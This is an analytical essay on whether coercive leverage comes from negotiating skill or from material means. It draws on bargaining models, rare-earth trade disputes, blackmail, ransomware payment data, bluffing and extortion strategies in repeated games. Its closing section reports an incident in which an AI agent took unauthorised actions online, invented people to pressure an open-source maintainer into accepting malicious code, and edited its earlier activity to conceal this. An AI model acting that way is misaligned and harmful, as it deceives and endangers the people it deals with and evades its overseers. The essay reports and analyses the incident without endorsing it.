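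In this model, the employer makes the only offer, so it already has all the bargaining power. Without guns, it must still leave the worker with ū, the value of the worker's alternative, or the worker will go. With guns, it can threaten harm g and leave the worker with only ū − g. Force can therefore push the worker below ū, which bargaining power alone can't do. A worker who accepts never suffers g, so the employer gains from the threat and not from its use. But it can make the threat only if it has already bought the guns.

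Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage for successful work by one unit. This saves the employer 0.8 units on average if the worker succeeds 80% of the time, but only 0.4 if the worker succeeds 40% of the time. Employers who want more effort therefore use more force, and a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. Better alternatives protect workers because they raise what a worker can get by leaving and lead the employer to use less force.

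Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply this to a puzzle about serfdom. Feudal control over workers weakened in Western Europe when labour became scarce after the Black Death, but serfdom became harsher in Eastern Europe when the population later fell. In their model, scarcity makes labour more valuable to lords but can also improve what serfs would get by leaving, and coercion increases if the first effect is larger. They suggest that Eastern serfs gained less from scarcity because towns there were few and weak, while Western demand kept crop prices high. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. Like Nash, they leave differences in skill out of the model, so we can't use it to judge whether a village with a clever spokesman got better terms than its neighbours.

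The model also includes a cost that the illustration omits. In the illustration, A pays nothing unless it attacks, and a deal leaves the total at 60. In the model, employers pay for their guns whether or not anybody runs away, and coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. Paying in advance changes who would want to be armed. If A's weapon cost 12, an average bargainer would not buy it, because the gain would be only 10. A bargainer with a weight of 0.9 would gain 26 and would buy it.

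### Where skill and means are harder to separate

These models are weakest in their treatment of commitment. In Nash's model, the parties must carry out the threats they choose, even though A would gain nothing by attacking once B had refused. Abreu and Pearce acknowledge this enforcement problem in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, but argue that it is much smaller when the parties deal repeatedly and can write contracts. According to the skill argument, however, good negotiators are able to make threats binding. Because Nash's model assumes that threats are binding, some of the results it attributes to material means may have depended on a negotiator's skill. The model also assumes that B knows what A can do, so A cannot bluff.

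The weight also reflects patience. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, two people take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and both lose from delay. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* notes that the outcome is close to Nash's solution if offers follow quickly and the two are almost equally impatient. If one discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 15%, the more patient one gets about three-quarters of the cake without being any cleverer. Similarly, *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share in a model where toughness may wreck the talks. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer has all the weight only because the rules let nobody else make an offer.

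Material means can affect the weight as well as the no-deal payoffs. For instance, a target that stands to lose everything may become more cautious. József Sákovics and a co-author propose a theory in which the agreement depends on how an open conflict would turn out, and they link the parties' relative power in that conflict to the unequal weights in the generalised solution.

Researchers can separate skill from these other influences by holding the situation constant. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had language models negotiate job offers, service fees and licences against one another. It measured each model's share of the surplus, had each pair play both roles, and estimated skill after adjusting for the advantages of role and of speaking first. If the talks failed, each side got a fixed BATNA payoff that nothing in the conversation could change. The resulting score is a fairly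 clean measure of skill, but it doesn't show whether a model could leave anyone worse off than no deal would, because the models had no means of trying.

The relevant no-deal payoff also depends on why the bargainers settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare bargainers who settle because delay hurts them with bargainers who settle because the talks might collapse. The relevant payoffs are what the first group receives during the talks and what the second would receive after a collapse. A strike hurts an employer every day the talks continue, but a threat to burn down the factory after the talks end counts for much less if both sides know that they will keep talking. A coercer's leverage therefore depends on when it can do harm as well as how much.

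### Authority, trust and intelligence

A broader version of the case holds that power in general depends less on mental ability than people think. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts defining intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel saw that by the same definition Stalin would be the most intelligent who ever lived. He had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means the ability to handle abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Physicists do not run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate less with this sort of intelligence than with height.

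Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and it gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled our intuitions, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Unlike heads of government, the players in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal among the European powers, start with roughly equal forces. They can therefore win by reasoning and talking better than the others, much as two bargainers with the same no-deal payoffs can differ only in their weights.

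Patel also distinguishes what intelligence does for a person from what it does for a society. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the rest of the world.

Authority counts as a means of coercion when it lets someone impose costs. A president who threatens sanctions relies on officials who will apply them, and the employers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model need laws that allow what they do. But authority and trust also get people to act without any threat. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales discusses power over others, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and repeats the example of an honourable basketball coach.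 The coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit. Much of the power that Patel describes is of this kind, so his essay is better evidence about leadership than about coercion.

Trust also makes it harder to separate skill from means, because a person may earn it by dealing well with others. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's theory to many parties, where each group may have threats of its own. What a group can credibly threaten depends on what smaller groups within it could do. In that setting, a negotiator who owns nothing may gain leverage, but only after she persuades others to side with her.

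Patel's argument has an obvious gap when applied to negotiators. One reader objected that he treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical ability, while power often depends on a wider set of abilities. We can infer little about people who are good at reading others and winning their confidence from the fact that physicists don't run the world. Patel calls his three examples of living leaders "very competent and clever", and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Another reader pointed out that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If reaching the top also takes charisma, ambition and a taste for risk, the people who get there will seldom be the best at any one of these things.

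The objection shows that negotiators aren't necessarily powerless just because clever physicists are. It doesn't affect the bargaining equation, which applies whatever kind of ability gives a party its weight. If A is unarmed, B is still left with 30, however socially gifted A is.

In a longer reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author imagines thousands of cooperating copies of an AI that combines a great physicist's understanding of the world with Trump's intuitive understanding of people. The author thinks humans could not stop such a system from pursuing its goals, but also says that a group's intelligence brings success when it has opportunities to use it in the physical world. The author expects AI systems to gain control of that world "so long as they are created and given the opportunity to do so". The author therefore accepts that intelligence needs a way to act on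 the world, and disagrees with Patel mainly about how easily a capable system would get one.

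## Infrastructure, information and resources as means of coercion

A payment network, a stolen file or a warehouse full of rare metals can be a means of coercion. Each harms a target differently, and how the target can escape also varies.

### Hubs that others cannot avoid

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that large networks tend to become easier to control as they grow, because people join the service that others already use and a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, began in the 1970s because European and American banks feared depending on a system owned by one New York rival. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and nearly every large bank depended on it. Its founders wanted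 cheaper payments, but a government could also use the network against other governments.

A state with authority over a hub can stop others from using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it brought back penalties that applied even to foreign firms with no American presence. Those firms had to take the penalties seriously largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes this kind of position as a source of bargaining advantage. In bargaining theory terms, exclusion from the hub lowers the target's no-deal payoff.

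The state can also watch what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everybody, and note that it helps a state understand its adversaries' intentions and conduct negotiations. This complicates the argument from skill, because some of the knowledge we would otherwise credit to the negotiator can come from the state's position. Access to the other side's bank transfers may help a mediocre diplomat understand that side better than a brilliant diplomat would without them.

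To use a hub in either way, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and the laws and agencies to give its operators orders. Whether a state has these does not depend on how clever its officials are. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies have both the jurisdiction and the institutions, provided they agree with one another. On the internet, the United States can make its large companies hand over information, but Farrell and Newman say it lacks the domestic institutions to require them to cut other states off. European privacy laws limit what internet companies may store, so European governments have less to look at.

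Targets can escape coercion by building another route. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of international communications, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Building an alternative is usually slow because a new network has to attract many users at once before it is worth joining. Where a commodity has many suppliers and needs no shared network, there may be no hub to control. Farrell and Newman use their histories of SWIFT and the internet to check whether their argument is plausible. The histories are good evidence that states can use hubs to harm targets, but weaker evidence about how often targets give in.

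### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, some of which are used in the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them. A country with its own deposits may therefore still depend on China to refine them.

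The dispute grew out of an earlier one over computer chips. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which most observers took as retaliation for American limits on selling chip technology to China. In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 29 September the United States announced it would extend its trade blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

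Ten days later Beijing went much further. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that companies anywhere in the world would need a licence from the Chinese commerce ministry to export goods that contained more than 0.1% Chinese material or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry would not license sales to military users. Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*.

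Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and suspended some higher tariffs until November 2026. It also postponed the blacklist rule, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium and similar minerals for a year, lifted a 24% tariff and promised to buy soybeans. It kept the licences it had introduced in April.

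We can say with confidence only that, before they met, Washington and Beijing had each made failing to reach a deal worse for the other. Both governments made threats and concessions, and nobody can observe what they would have agreed if China had refined only a tenth of the world's rare earths. We therefore can't be sure that the outcome was successful coercion, although it looks like it, especially since Washington postponed the rule that had come just before the October controls.

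To do this, Beijing needed refineries, a ministry that could grant and refuse licences, and customs officers who would stop unlicensed shipments. A licensing office also collects information. China had introduced strict checks on the final users of its graphite in the United States, and an official who reads such applications probably learns which buyers would be hurt most by losing their supply.

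The truce has held only in part. The Ukrainian report *Торгова війна на паузі* (24tv.ua) cites customs data showing that China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average. On 9 November 2026, a day before the truce was due to end, China extended the suspension of the October rules, but only until 10 January 2027. The United States also extended some of its own concessions, and its treasury secretary urged China to carry out its Busan promises "fully and immediately". China then renewed its suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. A day later the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on China.

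Skill might matter most in the timing. A two-month renewal keeps the threat credible because the ban is never more than a few weeks away. But it also weakens assurance, since American buyers can't count on the supply continuing, so it isn't clear that China gains on balance. Bonnie Glaser, an analyst quoted by Voice of America, observed only that the new expiry date roughly matches that of the tariff deal, so China may have chosen it as much to align the two dates as to gain leverage.

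Meanwhile the target has time to reduce its dependence. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the first pause let companies stockpile materials and find other suppliers. The controls of October 2025 got Washington's attention, but they also gave every manufacturer that uses magnets a reason to buy them elsewhere. A coercer with this kind of leverage therefore has to weigh what a threat gains now against how much sooner it ends the target's dependence.

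### How blackmail works

Suppose a gifted negotiator learns during a mediation that a councillor once hid a bankruptcy, and that he would lose his seat and about £50,000 if it were exposed. She could blackmail him by threatening to reveal it unless he pays. Her hold over him would come from the information rather than from understanding him well, so a much less perceptive person who had found the court papers would have the same hold.

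Most of what a would-be blackmailer knows about her target is no use for blackmail. Knowing that he hates confrontation may help her choose her tone, but it gives her nothing to threaten him with. She can coerce him with a fact only if disclosing it would hurt him, and it wouldn't if the people who matter to him already know it, perhaps because the local paper ran the story ten years ago.

She also needs to be the only person who knows, or nearly so. Suppose she is certain to tell if he refuses and to keep quiet if he pays. If nobody else knows, he should pay up to £50,000. If four other people know, and each independently has a 30% chance of talking anyway, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, even after he pays her. Her silence lowers the chance by only 24 percentage points, so it is worth £12,000 to him. If ten others know, it is worth about £1,400.

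Another drawback of secrets is that the blackmailer can't hand them back. A thief can return a stolen painting for a ransom, and the owner can see that the thief no longer has it. If the councillor expects the negotiator to ask for more every year, paying her only delays his loss by a year. At an interest rate of 5%, delaying a £50,000 loss by a year is worth about £2,400, so he should refuse to pay more than that. She might get more if she could commit to asking only once, but she can hardly sign an enforceable contract to do so.

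If the negotiator's target refuses her demand and she reveals his secret, she has nothing left to threaten him with, because she can't make the town forget it. The man who controls the wells, by contrast, can close a valve for a day, open it when the council gives in and close it again next year. Like anyone who makes a threat only once, the negotiator would also gain nothing by carrying it out, and she might attract the attention of the police.

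Negotiating skill can help a blackmailer set a price below what her silence is worth to her target, and show him that she has the papers without revealing their contents. It can't restore her leverage over him once the story is public.

### Locked systems and stolen files

Ransomware gangs break into organisations' computers and demand money. Some encrypt the files, so that the victim can't work without a key that the gang sells. Like closing a valve, this does harm that grows every day and that the gang can end. Others copy the files and blackmail the victim by threatening to publish them. Many gangs do both.

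A gang that locks files needs control of the machines before it has anything to negotiate about. In the account given in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021), attackers wait until they have enough access to compromise the backups too, because a victim with good copies doesn't need the key. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, tested how much this matters with cases from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. Of 430 organisations attacked between 2019 and the start of 2023, 28% paid. The rate varied widely with the state of their backups:

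| State of the victim's backups | Victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Not recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| No backups | 104 | 27% |

Victims with no backups paid less often than victims whose backups had failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organisations with valuable data are more likely to make backups, so those with none may have had less to lose. In a regression that controlled for revenue, insurance and other differences, victims with working backups were still much less likely to pay.

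Data theft made less difference to whether victims paid. Among victims whose data was stolen, 40% paid, compared with 25% of the rest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the regression. Among those who paid, ransoms were about 4.4 times as large when data had been stolen. All the attacks used file-locking malware, so these results don't show how well a threat to publish stolen data works alone.

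For figures on how often victims pay, we have to rely on companies that sell services to them, and these companies count different groups. In a survey by Sophos (2026), 48% of organisations that had their data encrypted paid the ransom. In *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), Coveware, which handles ransom negotiations, reported that a record low of 15% of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. Some of this large gap may come from differences between Coveware's clients and the organisations Sophos surveyed.

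The record of one gang, CL0P, is more telling. In each of several campaigns, it stole data from many organisations through a flaw in software they shared. *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (Coveware, 2026) estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the 2021 campaign. Veeam, which sells backup software, puts the rate at close to 20% and then about 2.5% for two campaigns in 2023, and at zero for one in 2024. CL0P's negotiating skill presumably didn't decline over those three years. Coveware says that the early victims had little idea what had been stolen, and that many saw payment as a practical way to end the problem. Later victims had more experience to draw on, though their stolen files may also have been less sensitive.

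Victims had good reason to doubt that criminals would keep stolen data private after being paid. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it, but paying for silence is "a payment for a promise from a criminal", according to an insurer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*. The insurer found that 30–40% of its customers who paid to keep data private failed to do so. Keys are more reliable. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three of the 119 victims who paid in its larger Dutch set of cases never received a key. Eight more got keys that were late or only partly worked, and at least nine faced a further demand for money.

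If these rates carried over to a firm that would certainly lose £1 million by refusing, paying for a key would save an expected £975,000, ignoring delays. Paying for silence, which fails 35% of the time, would save an expected £650,000. The threatened harm is the same in both cases, and the second threat is weaker only because the gang can't give the same assurance that paying will prevent it.

The same paper looked at 237 negotiation transcripts, and the results are consistent with skill having some effect. The gang LockBit 3.0 gave average discounts of about 8%, and 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20–40%, and about a third of their victims paid. But the gangs may have attacked different kinds of victim, and the size of the discount didn't predict payment once the researchers controlled for the number of messages exchanged. Long conversations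 often ended in payment, but victims who intend to pay are also more likely to keep talking.

SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that Coveware expects more gangs to go back to locking systems to regain leverage. If they do, it will be because their years of practice at extortion haven't made up for a weaker threat.

### Withholding money and goods, and paying enforcers

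Someone who has money or goods that a target needs can threaten to withhold them. Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from two older sources of economic power: a large market that others want to sell to, and a good that a trading partner can't get elsewhere. Trump's tariffs drew on the size of the American market. Carrying out such threats usually hurts the coercer too. For example, a tariff raises costs for domestic firms that rely on the imports.

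It can be hard to say when withholding is a threat. If a farmer stops selling grain to a miller because a brewery pays more, he has only refused to trade. If he would otherwise be happy to keep selling, but says he will stop unless the miller votes for his brother, he makes her worse off than if he wanted nothing from her. That is normally a threat, though if the test is what he owes her, the answer may depend on whether they have a contract.

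The rare-earth controls raise the same difficulty. China had been selling the metals and then proposed to restrict them, so the proposal is a threat when measured against the expected course of events. But governments commonly claim a right not to supply other countries' weapons makers, and Washington makes much the same claim about chips. The expected course of events can also change. If licences stay in place for ten years, buyers will regard them as normal, and a promise to relax them will look like an offer. When a ban is suspended for two months at a time, it is not obvious whether the ban or the suspension is normal.

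People with money can also pay others to do harm. Suppose a rich farmer outside the dry town owns no wells but has £200,000 to spend. He can hire men to block the main road for £5,000 a day, which will lose the town £20,000 a day in trade. His money will last 40 days, enough to do £800,000 of harm. Even if the council is sure that he would spend it all, it should wait out the blockade rather than grant a demand that would cost it £1 million. It should grant one that would cost £600,000, but only at the start. After eleven days, he has only enough money left to do another £580,000 of harm, so the council does better to wait.

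An owner who only threatens to close a well doesn't use it up in this way. The farmer also depends on his hired men to turn up and obey him, and the council may offer them more money or send the police. A good organiser would recruit more reliable men, and a good negotiator would see that £200,000 can't support a £1 million demand, but neither could make the blockade last longer than the money.

### The same means against different targets

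Whom somebody can coerce depends on the target's needs and alternatives as well as on what the coercer controls. The same ransomware gives a gang strong leverage over a hospital whose backups have failed and hardly any over one that can restore everything within a few days. China's rare-earth refineries give it much more leverage over a country that builds cars and missiles than over one with no factories that use rare-earth magnets.

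Leverage that supports one demand may not support another, even against the same target. The rare-earth controls may have helped China get a ten-point cut in tariffs. But after the Busan meeting, Trump said that the United States would still not sell China Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, which companies use to train and run AI systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing had already forbidden its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's AI chips, so it is unclear how hard it pressed for them. Washington would presumably have refused a demand to abandon an ally, however much the price of magnets rose.

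## Whether a threat can work without the means behind it

A man who owned no wells could frighten the council as much as the real owner does if the councillors believed he could cut off their water. The compliance condition depends on the harm a target expects, so a false expectation can satisfy it as well as a true one. People who trace coercion mainly to skill can therefore argue that a good enough liar needs no means at all. Their opponents have to explain how a robber with a toy gun can get a victim to hand over a wallet.

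### Belief and enforcement

On Nozick's account, a successful bluff is coercion. A robber who bluffs has coerced his victim if she gives in, but has at most tried to coerce her if she laughs and walks on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers seem to agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed, although success may depend only on the target's mood that day.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls this the "pressure" approach. His own "enforcement" approach requires a real advantage in power. His clearest cases are killing, injuring, shackling and confining people, because a prisoner can do almost nothing that her jailer doesn't allow. A police officer who handcuffs a suspect without a word is therefore coercing him on Anderson's account, but not on Nozick's, which covers only proposals. Threats, on Anderson's account, usually coerce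 by drawing on the same power to harm or confine people.

The two approaches can also disagree about threats that the target believes. In one of Anderson's examples, Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Under Nozick's conditions, Smith coerces Jones if Jones pays because he thinks paying will make the smashing less likely. Anderson asks why Jones can't put the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or rely on the police. If Jones could easily have locked the car away, the sledgehammer gave Smith little leverage. Anderson thinks we might then reasonably deny that Smith coerced him, even though he paid.

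Bluffers are a difficulty for Anderson because they have no power to enforce anything. He replies that their credibility comes from other people's enforcement. A state or a Mafia has its own record of carrying out threats, but a stranger in an alley doesn't, so his victim goes by what other armed robbers have done to people who refused. The bluffer is a free rider on what Anderson calls "the commons of enforcement powers", which may collapse if too many people draw on it without contributing.

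Anderson agrees with Nozick that a person without the means to carry out a threat can coerce someone. A robber with a toy gun can't shoot anybody, yet he gets the wallet, and Anderson counts a bluff meant to be believed as coercion whether or not it works. Anderson adds that somebody sufficiently like the bluffer must have had the means and used them.

### Three test cases

Anderson's claim implies that a robber's bluff with a toy gun depends on other people having had real guns, since that is how the victim knows what guns do. In a country where nobody had heard of guns, the toy would not frighten anyone. Even a real gun would not work as a threat there until its owner fired it. Anderson notes that people may not believe a threat based on unfamiliar abilities, even when they ought to be frightened.

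With a real gun, the robber can also take the wallet by force if the victim refuses, so her compliance only saves him trouble. Anderson gives this as one reason why a target might expect a coercer to carry out his threat. The robber with the toy gun has to hope that the victim doesn't refuse.

An empty extortion email is harder to classify. Suppose somebody emails a million people, falsely claims to have filmed each of them through a webcam, and threatens to send the video to their friends unless they pay $500. On Nozick's account, he coerces only the few who believe him and pay. If one recipient in 10,000 pays, he makes $50,000, so he hardly needs to be persuasive as long as the messages cost very little to send.

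The email's sender is a free rider, because criminals really have stolen private files and published them. But Anderson doesn't treat all blackmail alike. A threat to reveal someone's homosexuality or ancestry, where disclosure would make it unsafe for them to live in their society, resembles his central cases of coercion. He is less interested in blackmail over a person's own misconduct, since she put herself in the blackmailer's power. Most embarrassing videos also would not disable anyone as a prison cell does. The same email might therefore coerce one recipient and merely cheat another, depending on what each has at stake.

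Now suppose the water owner can carry out his threat, but the council thinks he is bluffing because someone has told the councillors that his valves rusted open years ago. They refuse, and the next morning he shuts off the water. Nozick would say that the owner had not coerced them, since they neither believed him nor gave in. Anderson could still call the threat coercive, because the owner was using a real advantage in power over the town. Either way, the owner still hasn't got his rezoning. The council will believe his next threat, but he has lost income and may face a lawsuit.

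For a single threat, the target's belief matters more than the coercer's means, as the skill argument predicts. But that argument also depends on skilled bluffers continuing to be believed when they have little or nothing behind their threats, which in turn depends on whether others who make threats can carry them out.

### How many bluffs the real threats can support

Let H again be the threatened harm and D the cost of complying, and suppose that complying ends the matter. A share b of all threats are bluffs, and coercers always carry out the rest. The targets know b but can't tell which threats are real. Refusing costs them (1 − b) × H on average, so they yield only while

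(1 − b) × H > D.

If H is 100 and D is 20, bluffs work until 80% of threats are empty, so each real threat can support almost four bluffs. A city with 50 armed robbers has room for nearly 200 with toy guns. If the police disarm 40 of the 50, the remaining ten can support fewer than 40 bluffers. If more than that keep bluffing, people will stop handing over their wallets to anyone. If nobody is armed, b is 1, refusing carries no risk, and bluffs never work, however well the robbers act.

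The limit is 1 − D/H, so a smaller demand leaves more room for bluffing. If complying cost 5, people would yield until 95% of threats were empty, and if it cost 50, they would stop at 50%. A swindler who asks many people for small sums can therefore keep getting paid when a much larger share of threats are bluffs than a kidnapper who asks for a fortune can.

Bluffers also make threats less effective for coercers who can carry them out. Once too many threats are empty, targets refuse all of them, and armed robbers must either shoot or give up. Those who shoot make threats credible again, at some risk to themselves, and bluffers can then return and benefit too.

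These results assume that targets know roughly how many threats are empty. Suppose a fortune-teller threatens a client with a curse unless he pays. No one has ever had the means to carry out such a threat, but a client who believes in curses may still pay. Anderson would separate this from normal coercion because the client could defeat the threat by reasoning better. It is still an exception to the rule that threats work only if someone has the means to carry them out, and it supports the skill argument.

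A threat to curse someone is harder to expose than most bluffs, because refusing to pay doesn't disprove it. A client who refuses and breaks his leg six months later may conclude that the curse worked. By contrast, if a council refuses a demand from someone who falsely claims to own its water supply and threatens to shut it off, it will find out within a day that the water is still running.

### Checking, repetition and reputation

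A target that can check whether a threat is real need not choose between paying and refusing blindly. Suppose that, in the example with H = 100 and D = 20, a fully reliable check costs 4. A target that checks first spends 4, plus 20 if the threat is real. On average, this costs less than paying at once if more than 20% of threats are bluffs. (Above 95%, refusing without checking costs even less.) A cheap, reliable check therefore lowers the share of bluffs at which targets stop paying automatically from 80% to 20%.

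Some threats are much easier to check than others. The council can send an engineer to look at the valves, and somebody who receives the webcam email can ask to see a single frame. But few people held up in an alley would risk testing whether the robber's gun works. Anderson observes that people who face serious threats may have trouble working out quickly what the coercer could and would do. A skilful bluffer can make this harder by setting a short deadline or choosing a threat that is dangerous to test. The bluff then depends on the target's ignorance, which may not last.

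The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda describes "program games", in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. This would make bluffing much harder, because a target could see whether a coercer would really carry out its threat. But in one of the agenda's examples, two robots make their moves by pressing buttons, and neither robot's code proves that its output will actually cause a button to be pressed. Similarly, a program might prove that it was willing to close a valve without proving that it was connected to one.

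The more demands a bluffer makes of the same target, the more likely he is to be exposed. If the target has a one-in-ten chance of refusing each demand, perhaps because it is in a bad mood, the bluffer has a 35% chance of getting through ten demands without a refusal. The first refusal exposes him, because no punishment follows. So repeated dealings tend to stop bluffers from succeeding, even though they make a real coercer's threats easier to believe.

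Bluffers can avoid this problem by moving on to new targets, unless the old ones warn the new ones. They can also borrow someone else's reputation. A swindler with no malware might sign his messages with the name of a famous ransomware gang. The gang would have reason to object, because every impostor who failed to carry out a threat would make the gang's next victim more sceptical. If the gang had locked a victim's files, it could prove this by unlocking one of them, which an impostor couldn't do.

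### Extortion in repeated games

Some game theory results on the repeated prisoner's dilemma seem to show that a player can use strategy to extort a larger share without bluffing or having greater means. In each round of the game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

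William Press and Freeman Dyson, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), showed that one player can hold the other to an unequal division of whatever they gain above 1 point a round. In one version, the extortioner's gain is always three times the opponent's. After each round, it works out a score, which is its own gain above 1 minus three times the opponent's gain above 1. The score then determines how likely it is to cooperate in the next round:

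| Extortioner's move | Opponent's move | Extortioner gets | Opponent gets | Score | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus the score divided by 26. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so these adjustments, and therefore the scores, must average zero. Its average gain above 1 is then three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

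The opponent can affect only how much there is to divide, and it does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds and averages 3.73 points to the opponent's 1.91. Each would have averaged 3 if both had always cooperated.

The extortioner still needs the power to hurt its opponent. Whenever the opponent cooperates, the extortioner decides whether the opponent gets 3 points or none. If the extortioner's defection did no harm, the opponent's points would depend only on its own moves, and no strategy could give it a reason to cooperate. The extortioner also uses this power, defecting in 4 rounds out of 11 even against an opponent that never defects. The result shows that when both players have the same power to hurt each other, the better strategist can take most of the gain. The same was true of the bargainers who could each ruin the other.

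Whether this is coercion in the ordinary sense depends on the baseline. The opponent is suffering a penalty if the baseline is the 3 points that each player could have had, but has only received a poor offer if it is the 1 point that each gets when nobody cooperates.

The opponent also has the power to defect. If it always defected, both players would drop to 1 point a round, so it would lose 0.91 points and the extortioner would lose 2.73. Press and Dyson pointed out that an opponent who understands this is really playing an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that people typically refuse unfair splits in that game, and that refusing one amounts to carrying out a threat that has failed. A purely self-interested player would accept the unfair split and would not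 carry out the failed threat.

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the strategies on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Participants played the repeated game against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs finished ahead of every person they played, as the theory predicts, but they earned less than the generous programs. Many people would not cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this reduced their own earnings, because it reduced the extortioner's by more.

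The experiment supports both sides to some extent. Strategy alone produced an unequal division between players with the same powers, but the weaker strategists used those powers to make extortion less profitable than generosity. Their resistance may not carry over to real coercion, because the participants could hurt the extortioner at little loss to themselves, which many victims can't do.

### The open-source maintainer

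An incident in 2026 showed what an AI agent might try when it has nothing to threaten anyone with. The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the institute has found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

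The invented people made the code appear to have independent support that it didn't have, much as a toy gun makes its holder appear armed. But a person threatened with a toy gun expects to be hurt, and the institute reports deceit and pressure without mentioning any threat of harm. The agent was therefore attempting deception rather than coercion, and it made no threat that the maintainer could disbelieve.

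We can infer little from the refusal about how often such attempts would fail. The institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, and that the margin was narrow. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have approved the code. The 19 actions also aren't independent trials, since most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Measuring how often deception by AI agents works would require controlled tests.

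The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. The institute can't yet say whether or when the agent realised it was dealing with real people. One such case can show that an agent is capable of using invented people to try to get its way without being told to, but not how likely this is under other conditions.

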